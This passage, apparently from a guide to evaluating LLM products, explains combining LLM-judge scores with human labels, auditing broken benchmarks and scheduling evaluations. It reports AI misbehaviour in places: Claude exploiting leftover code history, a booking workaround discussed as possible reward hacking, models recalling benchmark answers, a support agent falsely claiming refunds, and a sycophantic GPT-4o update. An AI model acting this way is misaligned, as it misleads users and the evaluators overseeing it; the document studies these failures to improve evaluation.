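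These figures make the judges look better than they are, because they hold only if the team can choose how many good and how many bad outputs are in its calibration set. Nobody knows which outputs are good until a person has checked them, so a team might have to label many extra outputs to get the right mix. The gain from a better mix can also be tiny. For the support company, the best mix would be about 121 bad drafts and 79 good ones, which would cut the margin only from 9.6 to 9.5 points.

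These results all concern the misclassification correction. Weighted prediction-powered inference can give the judge's labels zero weight when the judge is useless, so with the right weight it is never less precise than human labels alone. But the company has to estimate the weight from its labels. With 200 labels this adds little error, but with 20 it could easily cancel the benefit.

### How many human labels a judge is worth

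Effective sample size expresses the judge's contribution as a number of human labels. If n of N judged outputs have human labels and r² is the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts, weighted prediction-powered inference is as precise as

n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

human labels on their own. The company's r² is 0.375, so its 200 labels do the work of 200 / (1 − 0.375 × 0.9), or about 302. The 2,000 judge labels cost $20 and replace about 102 human labels, which would have cost $510.

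More judge labels add little after that. With 10,000 judged drafts, the 200 human labels would be worth 316. With unlimited judge labels, they would be worth 320, because the formula approaches n / (1 − r²), or 1.6 times n. This limit exists because the judge's labels explain only 37.5% of the variation in the reviewers' verdicts, and the rest has to be measured from the reviewers' own labels.

A team that knows how much precision it wants can also use the formula to work out how many human labels it needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that matching the precision of n* human labels takes at least n*(1 − r²) human labels, however many outputs the judge grades. To match 200 human labels, the company needs at least 125. If the judge grades 2,000 drafts, the company needs 130, and the total cost is $670 instead of $1,000.

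The same limit applies to comparisons between versions. The company needed 1,565 human labels per version to detect an improvement from 50% to 55%. With unlimited judge labels, it would still need about 980 human labels per version, which would cost $9,800 for both. The saving is useful, but testing every small change this way would still be too expensive.

Arawjo used simulations to find out how good a judge must be to be useful. Worthwhile gains began at an r² of about 0.4, where adding the judge was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and at least 1.36 times as many in every setting. At 0.6, the multiplier was about 2.3. At 0.2, it could be as low as 1.06, and he considers judges below 0.2 not worth using. For pass/fail labels, an r² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. The company's judge falls just short of 0.4, but using it still makes sense because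 it is already built and costs $20 to run.

These thresholds also depend on how many labels the team starts with. With 30 human labels, 300 judge labels and an r² of 0.4, the gain is equivalent to 17 more human labels, which would cost $85 at $5 each.

### Collecting the labels

The guarantees of prediction-powered inference depend on how a team collects its human labels. Arawjo recommends this procedure, here with the support company's drafts in mind:

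1. Check that the combination is worthwhile. There should be too many drafts to grade by hand, and people should agree reasonably well about them. Estimate the effective sample size from a plausible r² before paying for labels.
2. Tune the judge on other drafts. Otherwise the correction will be too small.
3. Draw the drafts for human labelling at random, separately for each version. If both versions answer the same customer messages, label both drafts for each chosen message.
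4. Collect at least 30 human labels per version. Below 15, don't use the correction at all.
5. Calculate r² on these labels. If it is below 0.2, either use the human labels alone or improve the judge and test it again on different drafts.
6. Apply the correction however high the agreement is.
7. Report the judge's exact model and prompt, how the team chose the drafts for labelling, who graded them, r², the correction and the effective sample size.

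The random draw is the step teams are most likely to skip, because it feels wasteful to have experts read dull, obviously good drafts. But if reviewers label only drafts that look interesting, the average gap is measured only on those drafts, and the correction carries the resulting error over to all 2,000.

In the earlier student-essay example, 30 human labels per topic were enough to remove the false difference that the six-model panel had found between topics (p = 0.31 after correction). Arawjo repeated the random draw 300 times, and the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of draws, as expected if no difference existed. The panel's r² was 0.42, so 30 human labels combined with the panel's scores were about as informative as 47 human labels alone.

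In the synthetic example where a judge's bias toward long feedback hid an improvement of 1.5 points, correcting the estimate with 15 human labels per version raised it from −0.08 to 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. This draw was fairly typical, but the correction changed the conclusion in only about 63% of repeated draws. In the rest, 15 labels were too few to detect the improvement.

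### The limits on saving human labels

Researchers were correcting automatic scores with a few human labels before LLM judges existed. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined scores such as ROUGE with human ratings of summaries and answers to questions. Their estimator is essentially weighted prediction-powered inference. It reduced costs by only 7% to 13%, and they proved that no other unbiased estimator could do better in the worst case with the same scores. Halving the number of human labels requires an automatic score whose correlation with human judgment is at least 0.707 (r² = 0.5). For one of their question-answering systems, ROUGE's correlation was 0.31.

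Chaganty and colleagues also identified a limit that comes from the people. Let γ be the variance between different people's ratings of the same output, divided by the variance in quality between outputs. With ρ for the correlation between the automatic score and the average opinion of many raters, human labels go at most

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

times as far. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect automatic score could do no more than halve the number of labels. When raters edited the summary instead, and the researchers measured how much they had changed, γ fell to 0.36 and the limit rose to about 3.8. But an edit cost $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

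The support company faces this limit too. Its r² of 0.375 holds only if the reviewers are always right. If a single reviewer is right 93.6% of the time, as in the earlier calculation of the human ceiling, r² falls to about 0.29 and the maximum gain falls from 1.6 to 1.4. If the reviewers' errors lean in one direction, neither correction removes the resulting bias, because both treat human verdicts as the truth.

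Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that for pass/fail labels, no unbiased method is more precise than weighted prediction-powered inference if it uses only a random sample of human labels and any number of judge labels. The most any such method can gain is therefore 1/(1 − r²).

They then showed that r² is limited when the evaluated system is at least as good as the judge. If the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true pass rate, r² is at most 0.5. Adding the judge's labels can then at best double the effective number of human labels.

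If a system passes 90% of the time, a judge that agrees with people on at most 90% of outputs makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad outputs. For example, suppose the judge catches all the bad outputs (10% of the total) but wrongly fails another 10% of the total. Only half of the outputs it fails are then bad, its r² is 0.44, and the maximum gain is 1.8.

The condition compares two abilities, judging outputs and producing them. Dorner and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion to tasks where both are about equally hard, such as multiple-choice questions, which the judge has to know the answer to in order to grade. A judge that only has to check whether a draft answers every question may well be more accurate than the system that wrote the draft, and its labels can then be more useful.

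The company will run into the limit as its product improves, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.90 and 0.70:

| True pass rate | Judge's agreement with people | r² | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.38 | 1.60 times |
| 75% | 85% | 0.36 | 1.56 times |
| 90% | 88% | 0.24 | 1.32 times |
| 95% | 89% | 0.15 | 1.18 times |

As the pass rate rises, the judge agrees with the human labels more often but becomes less useful. At a pass rate of 95%, its r² falls below the threshold of 0.2. If 90% of drafts are good and a judge passes a random 90% of them, it gives the right pass rate but adds nothing, because its r² is zero.

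Real judges often did worse than the theoretical maximum. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench's chatbot questions. The gain stayed below 2 except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often far below 2.

Using a judge's probabilities instead of a pass or fail helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. A company should therefore keep its judge's confidence scores if the judge can report them.

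Another way past the limit is to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, using the calibration labels to restrict each error rate to a plausible range. This prevents a few unrepresentative labels from producing an implausible error rate. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods, and up to about 30% lower when it also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

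### Splitting the budget

The variance of the weighted estimate divides neatly into a part that depends on human labels and a part that depends on judge labels. If V is the variance of a single human verdict,

variance = V × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

People have to measure the share 1 − r² that the judge can't predict. For the rest, the team can rely on cheap judge labels. With the best split of a budget, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether it goes to people or to the judge:

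(1 − r²) / (human price × n²) = r² / (judge price × N²)

Rearranging gives the number of judge labels to buy for each human label:

N/n = √[ r² × human price / ((1 − r²) × judge price) ]

For the company, this ratio is √(0.375 × 5 / (0.625 × 0.01)), or about 17, so it should buy about 17 judge labels for each human label, even though a human label costs 500 times as much. With $1,000, it should spend about $967 on 193 human labels and $33 on 3,350 judge labels. The combined estimate is as precise as one from 299 human labels alone, compared with the 200 it could buy without the judge.

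The exact ratio of judge labels to human labels hardly matters. With 10 judge labels per human label, the same $1,000 gives an effective sample size of 296, and with 50 it gives 287. The only harm in buying too many judge labels is that the money could have bought a few more human labels.

In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent rule for the unweighted method, with the judge's mean squared error in place of (1 − r²)V. If this error is nearly as large as V, their rule spends the whole budget on human labels.

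These calculations leave out the cost of building the judge. The extra 99 effective labels are worth about $500, much less than a week of an engineer's time. So a judge rarely pays for itself if the company only wants to measure one version's pass rate once. It can pay off if the company repeats the evaluation often or also uses the judge's individual verdicts to find bad drafts.

### Choosing which drafts people label

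A random sample uses many human labels on drafts where the judge is almost certainly right, so the company could instead label more of the drafts where the judge is likely to be wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, it has to know each draft's chance of being labelled and weight the draft by the inverse of that chance. For example, a labelled draft that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen counts as ten drafts.

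Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability of having a person label an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. When the expected error is above a threshold, people should label every such output. If the judge's expected squared error is four times as large on drafts answering refund complaints as on drafts answering questions about opening hours, people should label the refund drafts at twice the rate.

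Kim calculated the savings from such targeting. In one of her examples, a team wants the precision of 200 human labels and has two groups of 500 outputs, with a judge r² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best design needs 94 human labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A single random sample would need about 101, so targeting saves only 7%. Across the designs she examined, the saving reached 12.9% when the two r² values were 0.8 and 0.1, and was about 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3. A bad guess about the groups can add far more labels than targeting saves. In the same example, a team that labels 150 outputs from the group the judge predicts well and 45 from the other needs 195 labels for the same precision.

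Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues support the same conclusion. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions. Their targeted method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive grader alone. That grader was itself a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash with ten votes per comparison, so this result is weak evidence about human labels.

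Most of that saving came from combining the two graders. Targeting added little on the ordinary set of questions or on a question-answering dataset with real human labels. It added more on an artificial set that the researchers made by removing questions of medium difficulty. A version given the cheap grader's true error on every item often did much better, so the main difficulty is predicting where a judge will be wrong.

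Grouping answers before sampling them can reduce the error in an estimate even without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions by the model's stated confidence, simulated people checking 200 of them, and weighted each group by its true size. When the labels were divided in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample and 2.41 for the best possible allocation. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many labels went to groups with very few answers. Grouping by confidence works as long as the model's more confident answers are right more often, even if its stated confidence is inaccurate.

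For the support company, the obvious groups are the drafts that the judge passes and those that it fails. A passed draft is good 75% of the time and a failed one 12.5% of the time, so the quality of a passed draft is less certain and passed drafts should get more than a proportional share of the labels. The best allocation gives them about 132 of the 200 labels instead of the proportional 120, but this lowers the variance by less than 2%, so a proportional random sample is almost as good and simpler.

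Targeting is much more useful for finding faults than for estimating a pass rate. If the reviewers have an hour to spare, they should read drafts that get different verdicts when the judge runs twice. The company can use what they find to improve the product and the rubric, but it has to leave their labels on these drafts out of the pass rate unless it recorded each draft's chance of selection.

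## Auditing the tasks and graders

The corrections in the previous section align a judge's scores with reviewers' verdicts, but they can't help if the task is broken. Suppose one of the support company's test messages refers to an attached photo that the evaluation software never loads. Every draft fails, and the reviewers and the judge agree that it should, but the company learns nothing about its product. In meta-evaluation, people therefore also need to check whether the tasks, the graders and the surrounding software measure what the team thinks they measure.

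### Reading transcripts

The basic method is to read transcripts and ask whether each verdict is fair. Anthropic expects a fair failure to show clearly what the system got wrong and why, and doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some transcripts. For the support company, the procedure could look like this:

1. Draw one random sample of runs that passed and another of runs that failed, with at most one run per task. Hide which version of the product produced them.
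2. Read the task and decide what a good reply would contain. Then read the transcript, including any order lookups, and decide on a verdict before looking at the recorded one.
3. Trace each unfair verdict to its source. The task may lack information, the grader may reject a valid reply or accept a bad one, or the set-up may have failed, for example because a lookup timed out.
4. Search the other runs for the same fault.
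5. Repair it, and confirm that the repaired grader passes a known good reply and fails a known bad one.
6. Score every version again and compare the old and new scores. If only the grader changed, regrading the stored outputs is enough. If the task or the set-up changed, the company has to rerun the product.

Tasks that a frontier model fails on every one of many attempts are worth checking before any random sample, because according to Anthropic the usual cause is a broken task. Writing a reference solution, an answer that passes all the graders, proves that a task is solvable. Surprising successes are also worth checking. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes that earlier runs had left behind.

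A team that corrects grading errors has to do so for every version it compares. Suppose two versions each have a true pass rate of 50%, but the grader wrongly fails good drafts amounting to 5% of each version's output, so both score 45%. If the team checks and corrects only the new version's failures, its score rises to 50% and it appears to have improved by 5 points.

### How many transcripts to read

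If a fault affects a share f of runs, a random sample of n transcripts misses it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), which is roughly 3/f. The times and costs below assume a transcript takes five minutes to read, which is optimistic for systems that take many steps.

| Share of runs affected | Transcripts needed | Time | Cost |
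|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 1.2 hours | $70 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours | $145 |
| 5% | 59 | 4.9 hours | $295 |
| 2% | 149 | 12.4 hours | $745 |
| 1% | 299 | 24.9 hours | $1,495 |

These numbers hold only if the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. For a fault that affects 5% of runs, a reader who notices it only half the time needs 119 transcripts instead of 59, and a reader who has to see it twice before suspecting a pattern needs 93.

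The numbers also hold only if runs are independent. A broken task usually spoils all of its runs, so if 5% of tasks are broken, a sample of 60 transcripts, six from each of ten tasks, has only a 40% chance of including a broken task.

Reading passes and failures separately makes the search more efficient, because a fault that fails good drafts shows up only among the failures. If the fault affects 5% of all runs and half the runs fail, it accounts for 10% of the failures, and 29 failed transcripts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 10% of runs fail, the fault accounts for half the failures, and five transcripts are enough.

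Benchmark faults tend to be found late because they cause a larger share of failures as systems improve. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks, five of which nobody can pass. A weak system that solves half of the other 95 fails about 52 tasks, only five of them because of the benchmark. A strong system that solves 90 of the 95 fails ten, and the benchmark causes half of those failures.

### What repairs do to scores

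CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark's hardest version. The score rose to 95% after the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini investigated.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's maintainers in December 2025, attributes most of the increase, from 42% to 78%, to replacing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The rest came from grading changes, in which the maintainers regraded eight tasks by hand as correct and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online.

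Some grading faults came from a reasonable precaution. The maintainers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Nobody noticed at first because the best agents then scored about 20%, and few got far enough to hit the problem.

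Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the old scaffold but 42% with the new one, so which of the two Opus models looked better depended on the scaffold. The 95% is also hard to compare with other scores, because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a hand-checked figure only for Opus 4.5, and other models may have lost points to the same faults.

In another case, people can reasonably disagree about whether the grader was wrong. In one τ²-bench customer service simulation, an airline customer asks to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbids this, and the expected response is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the customer's cabin and then changing the flights, because the policy allowed upgrades and allowed flight changes in other cabins. The benchmark counted this as a failure.

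Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents calls this workaround a better solution for the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it legitimate, but adds that in other contexts such a workaround could count as reward hacking (gaming a rule or objective in a way its designers didn't intend). Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". Which description is right depends on what the airline wanted, and that can't be determined from the transcript. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out every route to a modification, the model stopped using the workaround. The support company would likewise have to ask whoever is responsible for its refund policy before deciding whether such a draft passes.

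Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed several other set-up and grading faults:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The faults had hidden a ten-point gap between the first two models. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was correcting a test of its own models. But it submitted the fixes to the benchmark's authors and advised against using the airline tasks to compare models.

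Set-up faults can be just as large. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, up to 13% of runs failed for technical reasons, mainly because the test machines ran out of memory. Raising the machines' limits cut these failures to below 1% of runs.

A grader can penalize models for following instructions. Anthropic's guide describes several METR tasks that told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

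METR has since revised its task collection for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to game or the scoring was wrong. It also added 73 tasks. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. These changes reflect the repairs, the new tasks, chance and a switch to different evaluation software. To isolate the effect of the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs and concluded that the switch explained a relatively small share of the changes. A team that changes several things at once needs a comparison like this to know why its scores changed.

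### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified came out of a 2024 audit in which OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

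OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the implementation that the problem description never mentioned. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs. The description covers one of them, and the tests cover all three.
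- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems. If no model can fairly pass those 82, the highest fair score is about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left room for only about three more points.

Models could pass some of the faulty problems by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark's problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly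 reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

The February audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was suited to finding tests that are too strict. It could reveal little about tests that are too easy to pass, the weakness behind many of the rejections by METR's maintainers.

OpenAI looked for both in its next audit, in July, which covered SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

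In one review, AI agents investigated each task. They could read its code, run the tests and study why models had failed, which helped them distinguish gaps in the instructions from details a competent programmer would work out from the surrounding code. The agents made several independent passes, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review classed 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

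In the other, five trained engineers reviewed each task. They judged it from the description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

Both reviews used four main categories of fault. Two of them, tests that demand unstated details and descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce, match the February findings. The other two are low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

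### How much of the audit AI can do

OpenAI's filter saved a lot of expert time. Five engineers would have needed 3,655 reviews to cover all 731 tasks, but they needed only 1,430 to cover the 286 that were flagged. When the agents called a task broken, the engineers' most common label was never "not broken", and the engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The engineers saw the automated analysis before giving their final labels, which may have increased the overlap.

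The engineers and the agent pipeline differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the pipeline for 4.1% (about 30 tasks). One likely reason is that a reviewer can spot an overly strict test by looking at a sensible solution that failed. When a test is too easy, the reviewer sees only a pass and has to imagine the incomplete solution that would also have passed.

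Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher than either figure. Reviewing a random sample of 59 of them would have taken little work. If the engineers had found no faults, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried auditing benchmarks with much less human work. They had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and report any contradictions. They tested this on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The best single model identified 13 of the 24, and five models together identified 20. Running all five cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes.

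The five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to review those that didn't match an expert correction, and identified five groups of strong possible faults. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models reported this problem, which the experts had missed.

People who know a subject well often overlook such gaps because they fill them in without thinking. Nine experts had helped to validate ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, but the models' findings led its developers to confirm 12 faults. One task's instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another task told the system to list drugs in a chemical notation, while the grading script searched for their ordinary names. The models were worse at finding faults that involved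 a field's conventions. All five missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", for example.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13% in mathematics, where most answers are easy to check, to 42% in safety.

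When the researchers checked 56 of the major findings by hand, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. If 73% of all the major findings were correct, about 19% of all the tasks would have a real major fault, not counting faults the agent missed. An earlier version of the agent, based on Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently fixed, or 17 counting partial matches. This suggests that the agent missed a fair number.

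Transcripts made a large difference to the audits. On benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without them, only about 53% of the major faults the agent found with transcripts also counted as major when it read the task files alone. Of the major findings they checked from the SWE-bench Verified audit with transcripts, 92% were fully correct. Removing every task with a reported fault raised average scores on that benchmark by 9.9%, but this is weaker evidence because deleting tasks that models tend to fail raises scores even if the tasks have no faults.

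Both projects left out tasks without a clear way to check the answer, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model could audit a rubric for tone. Tu and colleagues also stress that their findings need expert review.

The support company could therefore have several models check every task first. Tu and colleagues paid about 29 cents per task, so checking 200 tasks at that price would cost $58. A person would then check each reported fault before anyone changed a task, since roughly a quarter of such reports may not be fully correct. The same person would also read 59 transcripts from tasks that the models did not flag, which would cost $295.

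The company should test separately for graders that are too easy to pass, since OpenAI's agents were weakest there. It could write a few deliberately bad drafts for each kind of message and run the graders on them. For example, a check that looks only for the correct date will accept a draft that gives the right return deadline but wrongly tells the customer it has already passed.

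## Using both during development and release

The support company now has code checks, a judge and trained reviewers, but it can't use all of them on every change. Its developers may edit the product's instructions several times a day, while a human study takes more than a week. A workable schedule is to run the code checks and the judge often, and to use people for decisions where a mistake would be serious and for finding faults that the automated graders aren't designed to detect.

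### A working schedule

Suppose that the company handles 1,000 customer messages a day.

| Step | Trigger | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks on 100 stored messages | Every change | No labels | Whether to accept the change |
| Judge on 2,000 past messages | Every candidate for release | $20 | Which candidates to pursue |
| Reading transcripts | 20 every week, and 100 every fourth week or after an incident | $100 or $500 | What to fix and which checks to add |
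| Human study on 200 messages | Every major release, such as a new model | $3,040 | Whether to release, and whether to keep trusting the judge |
| Live experiment | A candidate that has passed the earlier steps | No labels, but some customers may get worse replies | Whether to give it to everyone |
| User feedback | Every complaint | $5 to read one | Which transcripts to read first |
| Monitoring with code checks and the judge | All the time | $10 a day | Whether to investigate or go back to the old version |

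With three candidates a week and four major releases a year, this comes to about $29,300 a year, not counting complaints. People account for about $22,600 of it. Engineering time is extra and could easily cost more. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar report in *AI Evals* that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on their projects.

Code checks run on a small, fixed set of messages covering the main features, past bugs and known awkward cases. Anthropic calls this a regression suite and expects a pass rate near 100%, so a drop suggests something broke. The company can also run its deadline check on live drafts and block any with a wrong deadline before they reach a customer. An LLM judge is usually too slow and too inconsistent for this.

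**The judge** grades each candidate's replies to the same 2,000 past messages. Its random variation matters because most candidates bring small gains. Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that the same judge's score at Airbnb varies by about 1% between runs on the same data, while real improvements are 1% to 3%. More than half of the outputs from different candidates were identical, so Airbnb stores each verdict and reuses it for identical outputs. This makes comparisons repeatable but not more accurate, because if the judge passes a draft only half the time, the stored verdict is still random.

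Some judges don't need to run on every candidate. *AI Evals* suggests running a judge nightly if it is cheap and still finds faults, and every two weeks or not at all if it is expensive and everything passes. A judge that checks for leaks of confidential information should run before each release, even if it has never found one, because a leak would do so much harm.

The company reads a batch of conversations and drafts each week to find faults that it has no check for. Part of each batch should be random, and the rest can be unusually long conversations or drafts that a grader flagged. For each confirmed fault, the company stores a new message for the code checks or the judge.

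The human study is the $2,040 one described earlier, plus one label on each of the old version's drafts for the same 200 messages, which costs another $1,000. The labels also show whether the judge's sensitivity and specificity have changed, and can be used to correct its scores on the full 2,000.

A **live experiment**, or A/B test, gives the new version to a random half of customers and compares what the two groups do next. If 20% of customers currently write in again within a week, the company needs about 6,040 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. That takes 12 days, which the company should round up to two full weeks because customers differ by day of the week. If the new version raised the rate to 22%, the experiment would cause about 140 more customers to write in again. Starting with 1% of customers limits the damage from an obviously bad version.

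Feedback and monitoring continue after release. Complaints are sparse and skew towards severe problems, so they are better for choosing which drafts to read than for estimating a pass rate. How often support staff edit a draft before sending it is a useful free signal. The judge's daily pass rate on 1,000 drafts has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a two-point dip on one day is weak evidence of a real decline.

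### What companies report

Most public accounts of schedules that combine human and automated evaluation are companies' reports about their own products, and they mostly describe successes. They are better evidence that a schedule is practical than that it works, because no company reports what would have happened without its evaluations.

Descript, the video-editing company that moved from manual grading to LLM judges, now runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions. According to Anthropic, Descript's criteria are not breaking things, doing what the user asked and doing it well. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) report in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* that Descript replays real users' projects and gets results on quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change. Descript uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide what it works on.

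Bolt, which makes an AI system that builds apps, started building evaluations only after its product was widely used. In three months it built a system in which programs analyse the code, AI agents test the finished apps in a browser, and LLM judges grade qualities such as instruction following. Anthropic began evaluating Claude Code, its coding assistant, with feedback from employees and users, then added evaluations for narrow matters such as concision, and later for harder ones such as over-engineering.

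Fin, whose AI agent answers customer support questions, has published one of the more detailed accounts of using both. Before a change reaches customers, the company replays a few thousand past conversations through the old and new versions. People read a sample, and automated judges grade the rest in under an hour. In 2024, a judge that checks for unsupported claims flagged a problem after developers gave the agent the full conversation instead of a summary, which had looked like an obvious improvement. The agent had started telling customers that it had processed refunds when it had no way to do so. Fixing this took about two months.

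People have also corrected Fin's judges. Reviewers labelled a sample and found that the judges that check whether the agent followed its instructions were too harsh and had been blocking good changes. The share of conversations that the agent resolves rose from about 30% in early 2023 to 76%, and customer satisfaction rose from 57% to 75%. Language models improved greatly over the same period, so these gains aren't all due to the evaluation process.

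DoorDash, a delivery company, tests its support chatbot on simulated customers. Warne, Gong and colleagues (*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, 2026) report that the company can run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes, which cut the time to test a change from days to hours. Engineers first adjusted a judge until it matched human labels, then used it to try dozens of ways of presenting case information to the chatbot. False or unsupported statements fell by 90% in simulation. Warne and colleagues write that the result carried over to real customers but give no separate figure.

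In Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, at least three product experts label real conversations, and their agreement with each other is the target for the LLM judges. Revising the prompts raised the judges' agreement with people from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* reports that Instacart's judges were over 90% accurate on criteria that depend on how the company works. They did less well on matters of taste, and were stricter than people about brevity. Instacart kept the brevity criterion only to flag large or unexpected changes, which is a sensible use for a judge that people don't fully agree with.

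Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. One change was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use of the product. Another was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no problem with it, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations after the complaints, one of them showed a 3% drop.

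Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers get. The bug had been hard to reproduce partly because an unrelated experiment was running only inside the company.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, a live experiment contributed to OpenAI's decision to release a bad update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

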